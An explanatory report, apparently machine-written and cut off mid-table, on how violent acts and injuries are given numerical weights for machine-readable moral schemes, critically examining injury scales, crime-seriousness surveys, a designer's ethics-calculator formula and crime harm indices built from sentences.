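# Putting numbers on violence: whose moral judgements a machine-readable scheme captures

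## What it means to give violence a number

Police forces, hospitals and software designers all have reasons to compare violent acts or the injuries they cause. One way is to give each act or injury a number, with higher numbers for worse ones. An analyst can then rank crimes or add up their scores over a year, and a programmer can write software that picks the less bad of two outcomes. Researchers who want artificial intelligence to respect moral values need numbers for the same reason. *ME* (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), a paper on modelling ethical values, describes the task as translating those values into "a machine readable format".

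The numbers assigned to injuries can decide whom a program hurts. In one example, a program must either break one person's arm or give three people a bruise each, and it chooses the action with the smaller total damage. If a bruise counts as 1 and a broken arm as 2, the program breaks the arm, because the bruises total 3. If a broken arm counts as 4, it bruises the three people instead. The totals tie when a broken arm counts as three times a bruise, or ten times if ten people would be bruised, and the program's choice changes on either side of that ratio. The ratio between the two numbers is in effect an exchange rate, which sets how many bruised people equal one person with a broken arm.

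The figures 2 and 4 both have a basis in emergency medicine. The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades single injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). In *Identification of major trauma using the simplified abbreviated injury scale* (2025), Eidenbenz, Gauss and colleagues tested a short version for staff without special training. Their chart grades a bruise as 1 and a closed fracture of an arm bone as 2. Hospitals also use the Injury Severity Score, which adds up the squares of the highest grades from the three worst-injured regions of the body. Under that score the bruise still counts as 1, but the fracture counts as 4. A program that used the grades would therefore break the arm, while one that used the score would spare it. The designer is responsible for either result, because the score describes a single patient and it was the designer who chose to add it up across three strangers.

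In this report, a *weight* is a number for how much an act or outcome counts relative to others in a calculation. A *machine-readable moral scheme* is a list of acts or outcomes with their weights, and a rule for combining the weights, in a form a program can apply. A *rater* is a person, or a model standing in for one, whose judgements are used to set a weight.

A scheme can be very short. Rigley and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It loses 10 points if it causes a collision and 50 if the collision involves a child. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) set out a more elaborate format in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*. For each moral value, such as fairness or security, an action gets two numbers between −1 and 1, one for how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and one for how praiseworthy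 it is not to. Their running example is a game in which agents who find litter in their path either kick it aside or clear it up, but a designer could use the same format to score a punch.

The rule for combining injuries matters as much as their weights. The program in the opening case adds up the weights on each side. A program that compared only the worst single injury on each side would spare the arm whenever an injured arm had a higher weight than a bruise, even if the alternative were three thousand bruised people.

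### Four choices

Anyone who builds a scheme must decide which acts to list, what unit to use, who rates the acts, and how to combine the ratings. Each of these choices can reverse the program's decision about the arm.

The list comes first because the program gives no weight to an act missing from it. If the list omits bruises, the program will bruise any number of people to save one arm. Rigley and colleagues point out that a designer who sets rewards by hand must define every distinct morally concerning situation in advance: a collision, a collision involving a child, and so on without an obvious end. Choosing the list also means choosing how finely to divide its entries. A list with a single entry for "injury" would count the arm as one injury and the bruises as three.

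The unit might be a grade of threat to life, a sum of money, a day in prison or a bare point on a scale. Units that seem to measure the same thing can produce quite different ratios. In *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, Lord Templeman described three types of assault in ascending order of gravity: common assault, assault that causes actual bodily harm, and assault that inflicts grievous bodily harm. The maximum prison terms he quoted were six months, five years and five years. Using those maximums as weights would make actual bodily harm ten times as bad as common assault, and grievous bodily harm no worse than actual bodily harm, which contradicts Templeman's order of gravity.

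Rigley and colleagues cite earlier projects that trained programs on the moral preferences of experts, programmers and lay people. There is no reason to expect raters from all three groups to give the same ratio. A surgeon who sets fractures every day may think of a broken arm as six weeks in a cast, while a bricklayer may think of the wages lost in that time.

Someone then has to combine the raters' answers into one number. Suppose a program must choose between breaking one person's arm and giving three people a bruise each. Five raters say how many bruises equal a broken arm, and their answers are 2, 2, 2, 4 and 10. From these same answers, a designer who uses the median, 2, gets a program that breaks the arm, while one who uses the mean, 4, gets a program that bruises the three people.

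### One bruise in five settings

Even after all four choices are made and a bruise has a weight, it may be unclear what that weight measures. Five people could get the same bruise, with the skin raised but not cut and about ten days of soreness, in five different ways.

The same injury can be lawful or criminal, depending on who inflicts it and in what circumstances. A surgeon may lawfully injure a patient, and in *Brown* Templeman called surgery both "intentional violence" and a lawful activity. A boxer may lawfully injure an opponent, although English courts have held since the nineteenth century that a prize-fight is unlawful. A stranger who injures a passer-by commits assault, probably assault causing actual bodily harm, since the legal test asks only for a hurt that is more than "transient and trifling". If the passer-by inflicts the same injury on the stranger while fighting off the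 attack, self-defence is a lawful excuse.

The fifth way is judicial punishment. In 1972 Anthony Tyrer, a 15-year-old boy on the Isle of Man, pleaded guilty to assault occasioning actual bodily harm and was sentenced to three strokes of the birch, as the European Court of Human Rights recorded in *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom*. Two policemen held him while a third beat him, which raised his skin without cutting it and left him sore for about a week and a half, according to the human-rights website EachOther. The punishment for causing bodily harm was thus an injury of much the same legal grade. Singapore still canes offenders, and it extended the punishment to scammers from 30 December 2025, as its Ministry of Home Affairs announced in *Commencement of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025* (2025). The Singapore Police Force, in *Caning for Scams and Scams related Offences*,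 gives the mandatory range for scammers as 6 to 24 strokes.

A doctor using the injury chart would record a 1 in all five settings. The chart covers only the bodily part of *harm*, which is the damage done to a victim whatever the reason for it. Fear and humiliation are also harms, and they may well be greater for the passer-by than for the patient.

*Wrongness* is how far an act breaks a moral requirement, and it depends on intent and circumstances as well as harm. On most views the stranger's punch is wrong and the surgeon's work is not. People disagree about boxing and birching. According to a legal text in the archive of the Center for Justice and International Law (CEJIL), the European Court held that Tyrer's birching was degrading. Singapore's parliament, by contrast, has made caning compulsory for some offenders.

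*Seriousness* is the overall gravity people assign to an act when asked, and it usually mixes harm and wrongness, which are hard to separate afterwards. If a rater gives the stranger's punch a 6 and the boxer's a 2, the difference presumably reflects wrongness, since the bruise is the same. But if the rater gives the stranger's punch a 6 and a stranger's theft a 4, the two numbers don't show how much of the difference comes from harm and how much from wrongness.

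*Justified violence* is violence that a person or society regards as permitted or required. The question here is whether an act is bad at all, more than how bad it is. A rule for deciding this would help a programmer, but English judges have looked for one without success. In *BM, R v* (2018), the Court of Appeal considered a tattooist who had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple, and split a third customer's tongue, all with consent. A plastic surgeon who saw photographs of the missing ear thought the work had gone "quite well", but the judges said that the quality of the work was immaterial and that consent was no defence. They conceded that the accepted exceptions, which include surgery, boxing, tattooing and the chastisement of children, follow no coherent principle. They called the exceptions "at best ad hoc" and said they reflect the values of society as judges recognise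 them from time to time. Those values change; duelling, as Templeman noted in *Brown*, was once lawful.

So a designer who wants a program to treat the surgeon and the stranger differently has to write in the exceptions one at a time, and cannot copy a principle out of the law. Serramia and colleagues' format allows this because it ties each action to the conditions in which an agent may face it. "Strike" can therefore have one entry for a person under attack and another for a person who is not, but someone still has to decide which conditions should have an entry.

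### Where such numbers occur

Criminologists give violence a number through crime harm indices, which multiply each recorded crime by a weight, such as the days in prison it would attract. Researchers in machine ethics propose explicit schemes in which a designer or policy maker enters the numbers. Developers of learning systems often collect examples that raters have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, instead of writing explicit weights. Training adjusts the program to fit the labels, and any weights end up inside it without anyone having written them down. Other researchers infer weights from a finished language model's choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025), for example, uses those choices to compute exchange rates between human lives in different countries.

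These schemes are meant to measure different things. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) aims to measure harm "independent of culpability", although its weights come from guidelines for punishing people found guilty. Injury scales measure only bodily harm. Surveys that ask the public to rate crimes measure seriousness. Serramia and colleagues score praiseworthiness, so their numbers belong with measures of wrongness. The car's penalties are harder to classify, because they attach to outcomes, as a measure of harm would, but their size reflects how strongly the designer wants the car to avoid each outcome. A label of "acceptable" on a training example combines wrongness and justification, since a rater who accepts a punch in self-defence has already taken the justification into account. An exchange rate from a language model is a preference, which might rest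 on harm, seriousness, wrongness, justification or none of these.

Using a weight from one kind of scheme in another is therefore risky. A program that judged conduct by harm weights would rate the surgeon and the stranger the same. One that sent ambulances according to wrongness weights might make the boxer wait behind a passer-by with the same injury.

A weight records somebody's judgement about how an act compares with other things, but it looks like a fact about the act. The entries "broken arm: 4" and "broken arm: two bones" have the same form, and a program handles them in the same way, but an X-ray can confirm only the second.

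Some weights are better supported than others. Doctors can check whether patients with higher injury scores die more often, and a score that failed this check would need revising. Rigley and colleagues hope to get more of this kind of support by replacing hand-set rewards with established mathematical models from the relevant field. For a drone that delivers disaster aid, they use equations that predict deaths, the number of people affected and the cost of damage. Their reward function multiplies the three predictions together, on the stated assumption that all three are equally important. Data can correct the predictions but can't show that this assumption is right, because it is a moral judgement, one that is easy to miss inside a formula.

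The judgement may not even be settled. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that exchange rates inferred from language models shift by a median factor of 2.47 when the surrounding task changes, for instance from a news article to a Reddit post. That is larger than the factor of 2 that was enough to decide who got hurt in the opening case.

A person whose arm is at stake could fairly ask who supplied the number, whether other people, including those raised elsewhere, would agree with it, and what entitles anyone to set it.

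## How judgements of seriousness are turned into a scale

Researchers have mostly used two methods to measure how serious people think different crimes are. In *paired comparison*, raters say which of two acts is worse, and the researcher computes a scale from the proportions. In *magnitude estimation*, raters give each act a number in proportion to a reference act with a fixed score. Both methods give each crime a number, but the numbers don't allow the same arithmetic. A program that has to choose between one broken arm and three bruises needs to add the scores for the bruises. Scores from paired comparison can't be added, and it is doubtful whether scores from magnitude estimation can.

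### Paired comparisons

For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Thurstone asked 266 university students to compare 19 offences two at a time. The offences included vagrancy, libel, rape and homicide, and made 171 pairs. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair, and had to guess when the two seemed equal. They also had a sheet of definitions, because some students in earlier trials hadn't known the terms. Thurstone wanted to measure seriousness as the students judged it, and accepted that they might be quite wrong by some objective standard.

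The method relies on the size of each majority. If 90% of raters think A is worse than B, and only 55% think B is worse than C, the gap between A and B is presumably larger than the gap between B and C. To work out how much larger, Thurstone needed a model of how people decide. In the model, an offence's apparent seriousness varies each time someone thinks about it, following a bell-shaped curve around an average. The width of that curve is the offence's spread. A rater who compares two offences in effect draws one value from each curve and underlines the offence with the higher value.

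The difference between the two drawn values also follows a bell curve. Its centre is the distance between the two averages, k − a, and its spread is √(s² + t²), where s and t are the spreads of the two offences. The share of raters who choose k is the part of this curve that lies above zero, and it depends only on

z = (k − a) / √(s² + t²).

Statistical tables convert the share of people who think one offence worse than another into a value, z, which is the distance between the two on the scale. A share of 50% gives 0, 55% gives 0.13 and 90% gives 1.28, so a pair with a 90% share is about ten times as far apart as a pair with a 55% share. Among the Chicago students, 75.4% thought forgery worse than bootlegging, which puts those two 0.69 apart.

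Each offence appears in 18 pairs, so there are 18 such estimates of where it belongs, and they do not match exactly. For this step, Thurstone assumed that the spread was the same for every pair, because the calculation was otherwise unmanageable. He then added up the values of z for each offence and divided the sum by the number of offences, which gave the offence's distance from the middle of the list. Finally, he moved the zero to vagrancy, which the students judged least serious, so that no offence had a negative score.

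After fixing the positions, Thurstone estimated a separate spread for each offence and used the positions and spreads to predict what share of students had called one offence worse than another. Seduction had a position of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438, and forgery had a position of 1.562 and a spread of 0.613. The distance between them is 0.711 and the combined spread is √(0.438² + 0.613²), or about 0.753. Dividing the distance by the combined spread gives a z of 0.94, which predicts that 83% of students would call seduction worse. The actual figure was 82%. Some other predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9.

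Because the positions came from the same answers, this tests only consistency. The scale could still have failed, since 19 positions and 19 spreads had to reproduce 171 majorities. The fit was weakest for the two gravest crimes in the list, homicide and rape. When the students compared them directly, 56% thought homicide was worse, yet rape came out higher on the scale because its position also depended on comparisons with the other 17 offences. Thurstone thought the reversal might be due to unreliable data. A program that used the scale would rank rape above homicide, contrary to the judgement of most of the raters.

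The scale sets distances by how far raters agree, with two offences one unit apart when about 84% of raters agree on which is worse. Suppose a second group of students had the same average views of seduction and forgery, but their individual views varied half as much. About 97% of them would call seduction worse, and Thurstone's method would place the offences twice as far apart, even though the average views had not changed. If everyone agreed on which was worse, the method could not give a finite distance. Distances on this scale therefore depend on the group of raters, and a large one may mean only that few of them disagreed about which offence was worse.

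### What each kind of scale permits

An *ordinal scale* gives only the order of the items on it. The injury grades in the opening case are ordinal, which is why squaring them could keep the order and still reverse the program's choice. One can use such a scale to rank acts or pick the worst of several, but adding up its numbers is meaningless because any other numbers in the same order would do equally well.

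On an *interval scale*, equal distances represent equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius. Thurstone's scale is an interval scale if the model of judgement holds. We can then say that the distance between two crimes is double the distance between two others. Dividing seduction's score of 2.273 by forgery's 1.562 gives 1.46, but this does not mean that seduction is 1.46 times as serious, because moving the zero one unit below vagrancy would change the ratio to 1.28.

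Adding scores across different numbers of people fails for the same reason. Suppose a bruise scores 1 and a broken arm scores 4 on an interval scale. Three bruises total 3, so a program that minimises the total will choose them over one broken arm. Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, we can add 1 to every score. Three bruises then total 6 and the broken arm scores 5, so the program chooses the broken arm.

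A *ratio scale* has a zero that means none of the quantity, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice another. Multiplying every score by ten does not change how totals compare. A designer needs this kind of scale before adding up harms, but having one is not enough. For example, speed has a ratio scale, but the speeds of two cars travelling at 50 kilometres an hour do not combine into a speed of 100.

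### Magnitude estimation

The psychologist S. S. Stevens developed magnitude estimation in the 1950s to study sensations such as loudness. If a rater has called one tone 10 and the next seems twice as loud, the rater answers 20. The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang applied the method to crime in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), and Wolfgang later directed a similar national survey. *National Survey of Crime Severity* (Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues, 1985), written for the US Department of Justice's Bureau of Justice Statistics, describes both the earlier work and the survey.

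Sellin and Wolfgang wanted to replace the crime index of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which simply counted seven types of offence. A car theft raised the index as much as a murder did, so a slight fall in thefts could hide a considerable rise in violence. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics report, they used components of offences from the Philadelphia police crime code to write 141 one-sentence descriptions. Juvenile court judges, police officers and university students rated them. Paired comparisons were impractical because 141 offences make 9,870 pairs. The final scale used 21 of the offences and the ratings of students at the University of Pennsylvania.

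A scale for police statistics that was based on the opinions of students at one university was easy to criticise, and Wolfgang defended it as exploratory. The national survey dealt with the objection about sample size. From July 1977, interviewers from the US Census Bureau questioned 60,000 adults in their homes. The list had 204 acts, each illegal in at least one state at the time, and each person rated 25. Census staff removed adultery because the interviews took place in a family setting.

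The interviewer said that stealing a bicycle parked on the street scored 10. Someone who thought an act half as serious should answer 5, and someone who thought it 20 times as serious should answer 200. There was no upper limit, and an act that should not be a crime could be given a zero. The analysts combined the answers to each item with a geometric mean, which multiplies all *n* answers and takes the *n*th root, to keep a few very large numbers from dominating the result. A single zero would make the whole mean zero, so this method handles badly the answer that an act should be legal.

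For the published scores, the analysts divided every result by the score for a theft of one dollar, so the bicycle theft no longer scores 10. Mises Wire's *An Approach to Assessing Crime Severity* lists the scores as if the bicycle theft were still the reference, which would make snatching a handbag with $10 in it (4.9) about half as serious as taking a bicycle. The one-dollar theft was not among the 204 acts. The survey team worked out its score in the pretest from a curve fitted to larger thefts.

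That curve is the best evidence for the method. Stevens had found that people's estimates of a sensation follow a power function of the physical stimulus, so multiplying the stimulus by a given factor always multiplies the estimate by another fixed factor. Money is the only thing in the survey whose size can be measured independently and compared with the ratings. A theft of $10 from outside a building scored 1.7, and one of $10,000 scored 10.9. A thousand times the money was rated about six times as serious, and each tenfold increase multiplied the score by about 1.85 on average. In the pretest, the ratings fit a power function almost perfectly. Ratings of violence can't be checked this way because there is no independent measure of the size of a stabbing.

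The pretest also showed how much the answer format can affect the scores. About 2,450 people took part, some with no upper limit on their answers and others with a scale that stopped at 1,000. Without the limit, a fatal injury averaged 732 and an injury that put the victim in hospital averaged 230, so a death counted as much as 3.2 hospital cases. With the limit, the averages were 823 and 379, and a death counted as much as only 2.2. A program that added up these numbers would let three people be hospitalised to save one life if it used the first set, but would let the person die if it used the second. The survey team attributed the difference to answers bunching near the ceiling and chose the open scale. That seems right, but the ratio still depends on the designers' choice of answer format.

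### The 1977 scores

The table gives a selection of the scores for violent acts in the Bureau of Justice Statistics report.

| Act | Score |
|---|---|
| A bomb in a public building kills 20 people | 72.1 |
| A parent beats a young child to death | 47.8 |
| A bomb in a public building kills one person | 43.9 |
| A man fatally stabs his wife | 39.2 |
| A person fatally stabs a victim | 35.7 |
| A bomb injures one person, who needs no treatment | 33.0 |
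| A bomb injures 20 people, who need no treatment | 30.5 |
| A woman fatally stabs her husband | 27.9 |
| A bomb explodes and injures no one | 24.5 |
| A person shoves a victim, who needs no treatment | 1.5 |

A bomb that killed twenty people scored only 1.6 times as much as a bomb that killed one. A bomb that hurt nobody scored 24.5 and a bomb that killed one person scored 43.9, so the death added 19.4. If each of the twenty deaths had added 19.4, the total would have been about 412, nearly six times the actual score. People may really feel that killing twenty is not much worse than killing one, or they may hesitate to give numbers large enough to express the difference. Raters using magnitude estimation are known to set high values too low and low values too high.

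The two fatal stabbings of a spouse have the same physical outcome, but the husband's act scored 40% higher than the wife's. The survey team noticed that scores rose when the victim seemed weaker than the attacker. A teenage boy beating his mother with his fists so badly that she was hospitalized scored 15.9, compared with 7.9 when the victim was his father. Some raters may also have imagined that the wife was defending herself, but the survey team did not ask them about this. Scores also varied with the weapon. An injury that required a hospital stay scored 10.4 if it was inflicted with a lead pipe, 18.0 with a knife and 24.8 with a gun.

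This is a problem for one of the survey team's defences of the original scale. The team argued that facts about the offender affect blame and punishment but not the damage to the victim, which is what a geographer of crime statistics may want to measure. The raters evidently did not separate blame from damage. Their scores measure seriousness, and a designer who used 39.2 and 27.9 as weights for harm would be treating a husband's life as worth less than a wife's.

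Some of the scores are out of order. A bomb that hurt one person scored above a bomb that hurt twenty. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' 1984 summary, *The Severity of Crime*, suggests that this might be because different people rated the two items. There were twelve versions of the questionnaire, and someone whose version had only the item with twenty injured could not compare it with the other. This explanation does not apply to the bomb that killed twenty people, because that item was on all twelve versions, so everyone who rated the one-death bomb also rated it. The scores for beating someone with fists are also out of order: 7.3 when the victim was hurt but needed no treatment, 6.2 when the victim needed a doctor and 6.9 when the victim needed hospital care. Differences of one or two points between items are therefore poor evidence that people think one act is worse.

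The bureau found that people generally agreed about the severity of particular crimes, with some differences between groups. Black respondents and other racial minorities tended to give lower scores than white respondents. Older people took large thefts more seriously than younger people did. Victims of crime gave higher scores than non-victims. Men and women did not differ significantly in their overall pattern of scores.

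### Whether the numbers are ratios

Parton, Hansel and Stratton (1990) argued in *Measuring Crime Seriousness* that the survey's version of magnitude estimation makes most of these group differences impossible to interpret. Respondents had to score each crime relative to a bicycle theft scored at 10. Suppose two people feel the same about murder, but one cycles to work and thinks stealing a bicycle is twice as bad as the other does. If both follow the instructions, the cyclist's number for murder will be half the other person's. A group with low scores might therefore consider crime in general less serious, consider bicycle theft more serious, or simply prefer smaller numbers.

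An earlier study described in the Bureau of Justice Statistics report gives some support for this. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Peter Rossi and colleagues asked 200 people in Baltimore to sort crimes into nine grades of seriousness, without using a bicycle theft as a reference. Black participants in that study rated crimes as slightly more serious than white participants did. A small sample from one city can't overturn a national survey, but because the difference changes direction between the two methods, it is weak evidence of what either group believes.

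The pretest figures suggest that many people did not score other crimes relative to the bicycle theft. That theft was set at 10, yet the average answer for a theft of $10 was 41. Few people can have thought that taking $10 was four times as bad as taking a bicycle, so their numbers probably drifted upwards as the list went on to knives and bombs. Dividing every score by the score for the one-dollar theft cancels this drift if it affected all the answers in the same proportion, but there is no way to confirm that it did.

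The survey team had commissioned laboratory tests to show that its numbers were true ratios. Forty students rated 30 crimes twice, once by typing a number and once by drawing a line, with longer lines for worse crimes. If both responses reflect the same underlying ratios, a crime with a line twice as long should get a number twice as high. The two sets of responses had a correlation of 0.98, so both methods put the crimes in nearly the same order. But the ratios depended on the method, and before any correction, a line twice as long went with a number roughly three times as high. The experimenters then adjusted the line lengths for bias, using a correction chosen to produce the expected relation, and judged the scale valid.

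A test of ratios that includes such a correction is weak. Parton and colleagues went further and called the laboratory studies irrelevant to whether the survey's method was adequate. The students had done a somewhat different task, since they chose their own number for the first crime instead of starting from 10.

People agree more on the order of crimes than on their scores. The criminologist Robert Figlio compared 216 university students with 717 inmates of an adult prison and a juvenile institution in New Jersey. Every group put 20 offences in much the same order, which is *rank agreement*. The groups agreed less on the distances between offences and little on the absolute numbers, which together make up *level agreement*. The same distinction applies to the replications abroad.

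### Adding scores

Sellin and Wolfgang's index scores an event by adding the weights of its parts. If a robber injures someone and takes $50, the score is the weight for the injury plus the weight for the money. They never asked raters to judge such combined events, so adding the weights was an assumption. The British researchers Pease, Ireson and Thorpe tested a simple case in 1974 by asking 286 people how serious two offences of the same kind were, compared with one. 32% said twice as serious, and 48% said less. In a second study of 222 people, 18% said twice and 75% said less. Wagner and Pease concluded in 1978 that seriousness is not additive.

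The survey team replied that these studies counted how many people gave exactly double, when the task is to estimate the average relation between parts and wholes. It preferred an experiment by Wellford and Wiatrowski, who had 118 students in Florida rate whole events and their components. The summed component ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings of whole events. Pease's side objected that a correlation can be high even when the sums are wrong, because it shows only that the two sets of numbers rise together. The results for individual events support this objection, since one event that the students rated at 16.3 as a whole came to 37.3 when its parts were added, although most of the others were much closer.

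Later work partly explains this pattern. Gottfredson, Young and Laufer varied the sum of money stolen, from $5 to $10,000, in crimes of different gravity. The amount clearly affected seriousness ratings for a simple theft, had less effect for a robbery, and had almost none when the victim had been raped or killed. The national data show the same effect. Adding the separate scores for a kidnapping and a $10,000 theft gives 32.9, but the survey team estimated 25.6 from ratings of combined events.

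The team defended adding scores on practical grounds. For losses below $1,000, the sums nearly matched the combined ratings, and in the police records of people born in Philadelphia in 1958, 99% of offences that combined injury and theft involved smaller losses than that. This evidence makes it reasonable to add a modest theft to an assault when scoring a police report. It doesn't cover offences with several victims, where a program that compares violent outcomes would most often need to add scores. On the survey's scale, two bombs that each kill one person score a total of 87.8, while one bomb that kills twenty scores 72.1, so a program that added the published scores would choose to save the two people rather than the twenty.

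Critics also doubted that weights were useful. Alfred Blumstein applied average seriousness weights to the FBI's figures for 1960 to 1972, and the result had a correlation of 0.9994 with the unweighted count because property crimes so outnumber violent ones. The criminologist Stanley Turner answered that few decisions concern a national total. Weights matter a great deal to a prosecutor choosing which of two defendants to pursue, who needs to know which offence was worse. A program choosing between two injuries faces the same kind of decision, so Blumstein's result gives little reason to think weights are unimportant there.

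Police statisticians have since looked for other sources of weights. The Police Foundation (2017), a British policing think tank, observed that opinion seemed to be moving away from questionnaires and towards court sentences as the most democratically "objective" way to compare offences.

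## Numbers set by a designer, a court or a panel of experts

Surveys are slow and expensive, and most people who need weights have never run one. Instead, a designer can choose the numbers alone, a police analyst can take them from sentencing law, and an army can ask its lawyers and officers. The resulting weights can differ widely. Even within one country's law, the weight of a murder relative to an ordinary assault can vary almost thirtyfold, depending on which part of the law the analyst uses.

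### A designer's formula

*Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, proposes a machine-readable moral scheme for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the mental work people do. The author lists basic ways to destroy value, such as death, pain and the violation of rights, and basic ways to build it. The scheme breaks other acts down into these entries, so arson counts as property damage plus a violation of property rights, and perhaps a death. For each option, the program adds up the weights of everything gained and lost, then picks the option with the best total. The author chose the relative weights by "feel", to match personal moral intuitions, and doesn't claim that those intuitions are the right ones.

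A scheme like this holds one person's judgements on many questions. The author weights pleasure at least 1,000 times lower than pain and gives animals no rights. The author has not finished the weights for the value of a human life, but expects them to reflect earning potential, reproductive potential and "cuteness/attractiveness", among other things. Many people would object to a program that valued lives partly by looks, but they could not tell from its totals alone that it did.

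The same designer later wrote an equation for the weight of killing someone:

w = 1,000,000 × (1 − hc) / (1 + 9,999h)

Here *h* is how far the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the person's share of the responsibility for being there. Letting a typical person die has a weight of 1. The designer calls *w* a conscience weight because it should be proportional to the pain that someone with an ideal conscience would feel. The program chooses the option with the lowest total weight, so if nothing else is at stake, it will kill one person only if that saves more than *w* others. The weight is 1,000,000 for someone wholly out of danger (*h* = 0) and 100 for an innocent person directly in the path of the danger (*h* = 1, *c* = 0).

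A person who is barely in harm's way might have *h* at 0.001 and *c* at 0.5. The formula then divides 999,500 by 10.999, which gives a weight of about 91,000. A program using it would let 90,000 people die rather than kill this one. The designer wants a result of this kind. The original post argues that rights should count for much more than total welfare, so that a powerful system does not violate them on a massive scale for the "greater good".

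For a reckless driver, *h* is 0.99 and *c* is 0.98. The top of the fraction is 29,800 and the bottom is about 9,900, so the weight is about 3. In the designer's example, a distracted driver is about to hit a pedestrian, and a program could steer the car into a barrier, which would injure the driver instead. The program does nothing if one pedestrian is at risk, but steers into the barrier if there are four.

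The designer chose the driver's 0.99 and 0.98 rather than measuring them. The designer sorted blame into eight levels, from freak accident to premeditated malice, and imagined how many blameless people one might let die before killing someone at each of the higher levels. The designer then picked values of *h* and *c* that made the formula return roughly that number, so at these levels the formula only makes the designer's intuition look like a calculation. A person who acts on a sudden bad intention gets a weight of 0.01, and one who planned the act gets 0.001.

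Small changes to these inputs can also reverse the program's choice, and nobody can assess a driver's culpability to the nearest percentage point. If *c* is 0.97, the driver's weight rises to about 4.01 and saving four pedestrians is no longer enough. If *c* is 0.99, the weight falls to about 2.01 and saving three is enough.

The designer concedes that the weights are debatable, but thinks they could probably change only within limited ranges before the results became obviously counterintuitive. The published weights already give such a result. When it is unclear how blameworthy someone is, the designer suggests averaging the weights by probability. Suppose the program calculates a 99% chance that a person with a gun has planned a massacre and a 1% chance that the person is an innocent bystander with a weight of 91,000. The average is about 910, so the program would let 900 people die rather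 than shoot.

The designer's main defence is that the scheme is a template, so people with other intuitions can refit the equations to match them. The trolley problem, which the designer used heavily in building the calculator, is a good test of this. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The designer thinks the bystander should not divert it, and the formula gives the same answer because an innocent person on the track has a weight of 100. Someone who thinks the bystander should save the five needs a weight below 5, and can get one by changing the 9,999 in the formula to 200,000.

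That change affects every other case too. The reckless driver's weight falls from 3 to 0.15, so the program would now injure the driver to save a single pedestrian. To bring the weight back to 3, the new user would have to lower the driver's culpability from 98% to 41%, although the driving is the same. So other people can refit the template, but only by adjusting "culpability" until the answer looks right. With enough adjustable numbers, a user could match any list of intuitions, but that would be little evidence that the program would match their intuitions in the next case.

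One commenter on the post doubted that a short formula could ever be enough, and guessed that a decent calculator of human values would need terabytes of information. The commenter also warned that a program pushing hard to maximise a rough approximation of those values would exploit its errors. One merit of the formula is that it is public, so anyone can find its faults with simple arithmetic.

### Sentences as weights

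An analyst who takes weights from sentencing law avoids relying on one person's feelings. In England and Wales, sentencing guidelines give judges a starting point for each offence, which they adjust to the circumstances. For the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, Sherman and colleagues took the lowest starting point for an offender with no previous convictions and converted it into days. The starting point for homicide is 15 years, so its weight is 5,475.

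| Offence | Weight in days |
|---|---|
| Homicide | 5,475 |
| Rape | 1,825 |
| Grievous bodily harm with intent | 1,460 |
| Robbery | 365 |
| Assault causing actual bodily harm | 20 |
| Common assault | 1 |

Sherman (2020), in *How to Count Crime*, gives the example of a village with 100 bicycle thefts, 20 burglaries and two murders in a year. A plain count gives 122 crimes, and the murders hardly affect it. The index multiplies the thefts by 2, the burglaries by 19 and the murders by 5,475, for a total of 11,530 days, 95% of which come from the murders.

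The weighting also changes the national trend. Between 2002/03 and 2011/12, the number of recorded crimes of the types Sherman and colleagues examined fell by 37%, but their total weight fell by only 21%. Much of the fall in the count came from thefts and criminal damage, which have low weights.

These weights are much further apart than the ones the American public gave in 1977. In that survey, a fatal stabbing scored about 24 times as much as a shove that left the victim unhurt. In the Cambridge index, a homicide equals 5,475 common assaults. The offences don't match exactly, but that can't explain a gap of this size. Survey raters bunch their numbers together, while judges can send one offender to prison for 15 years and fine another. A program that adds up harms would behave very differently with the two sets of weights, and with the survey's it would let someone die to prevent 25 shoves.

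Sherman and colleagues think that an index needs democratic backing for officials to adopt it. They argue that theirs has it because Parliament gave the job of writing sentencing guidelines to a council of judges and other experts, and because the guidelines take account of opinion polls, precedents and research on the costs of crime. This is a serious advantage over a formula written by one designer. But Parliament asked the council to set starting points for sentences, not to decide how many assaults equal a murder. Police officers in Britain, Australia and Latin America told Sherman and colleagues that they could not use the index openly until their governments approved it. The officers evidently saw weighting harm as a separate decision from sentencing.

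The index is also supposed to leave out culpability. Using the starting point removes the offender's record but not intent, which is part of the definition of some offences, such as grievous bodily harm with intent. *Working Paper on the Development of the Queensland Crime Harm Index* (Ransley and Murphy, 2024) notes that penalties generally reflect both the seriousness of an offence and the moral wrongness of the act and the offender. The Cambridge weights therefore measure something closer to seriousness than to harm.

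Many minor offences carry a fine or unpaid work instead of prison. For these, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*, the score is the number of days it would take to earn the money for the fine or do the work. A stolen bicycle scores 2, roughly the number of days someone on the minimum wage needs to earn £120. A burglary scores 19, which is 150 hours of unpaid work at eight hours a day. Counting these days as equal to days in a cell exaggerates minor crimes relative to grave ones, unless a day at work is as bad as a day in prison. The conversion also produces some odd ties, such as the 2016 version's equal weights for assault causing actual bodily harm, picking a pocket and stealing a car.

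Sweden has no sentencing guidelines, so anyone building a crime harm index there has to find another source for its weights. *Designing the Swedish Crime Harm Index* (Kärrholm, Neyroud and Smaaland, 2020) compares five. The table shows the weight in days that each source gives to murder and to ordinary assault, and how many assaults would equal one murder.

| Source of weights | Murder | Ordinary assault | Assaults per murder |
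|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates by five judges | 6,205 | 91 | 68 |
| Average of actual sentences | 3,819 | 126 | 30 |
| Minimum sentence in law | 3,650 | 14 | 261 |
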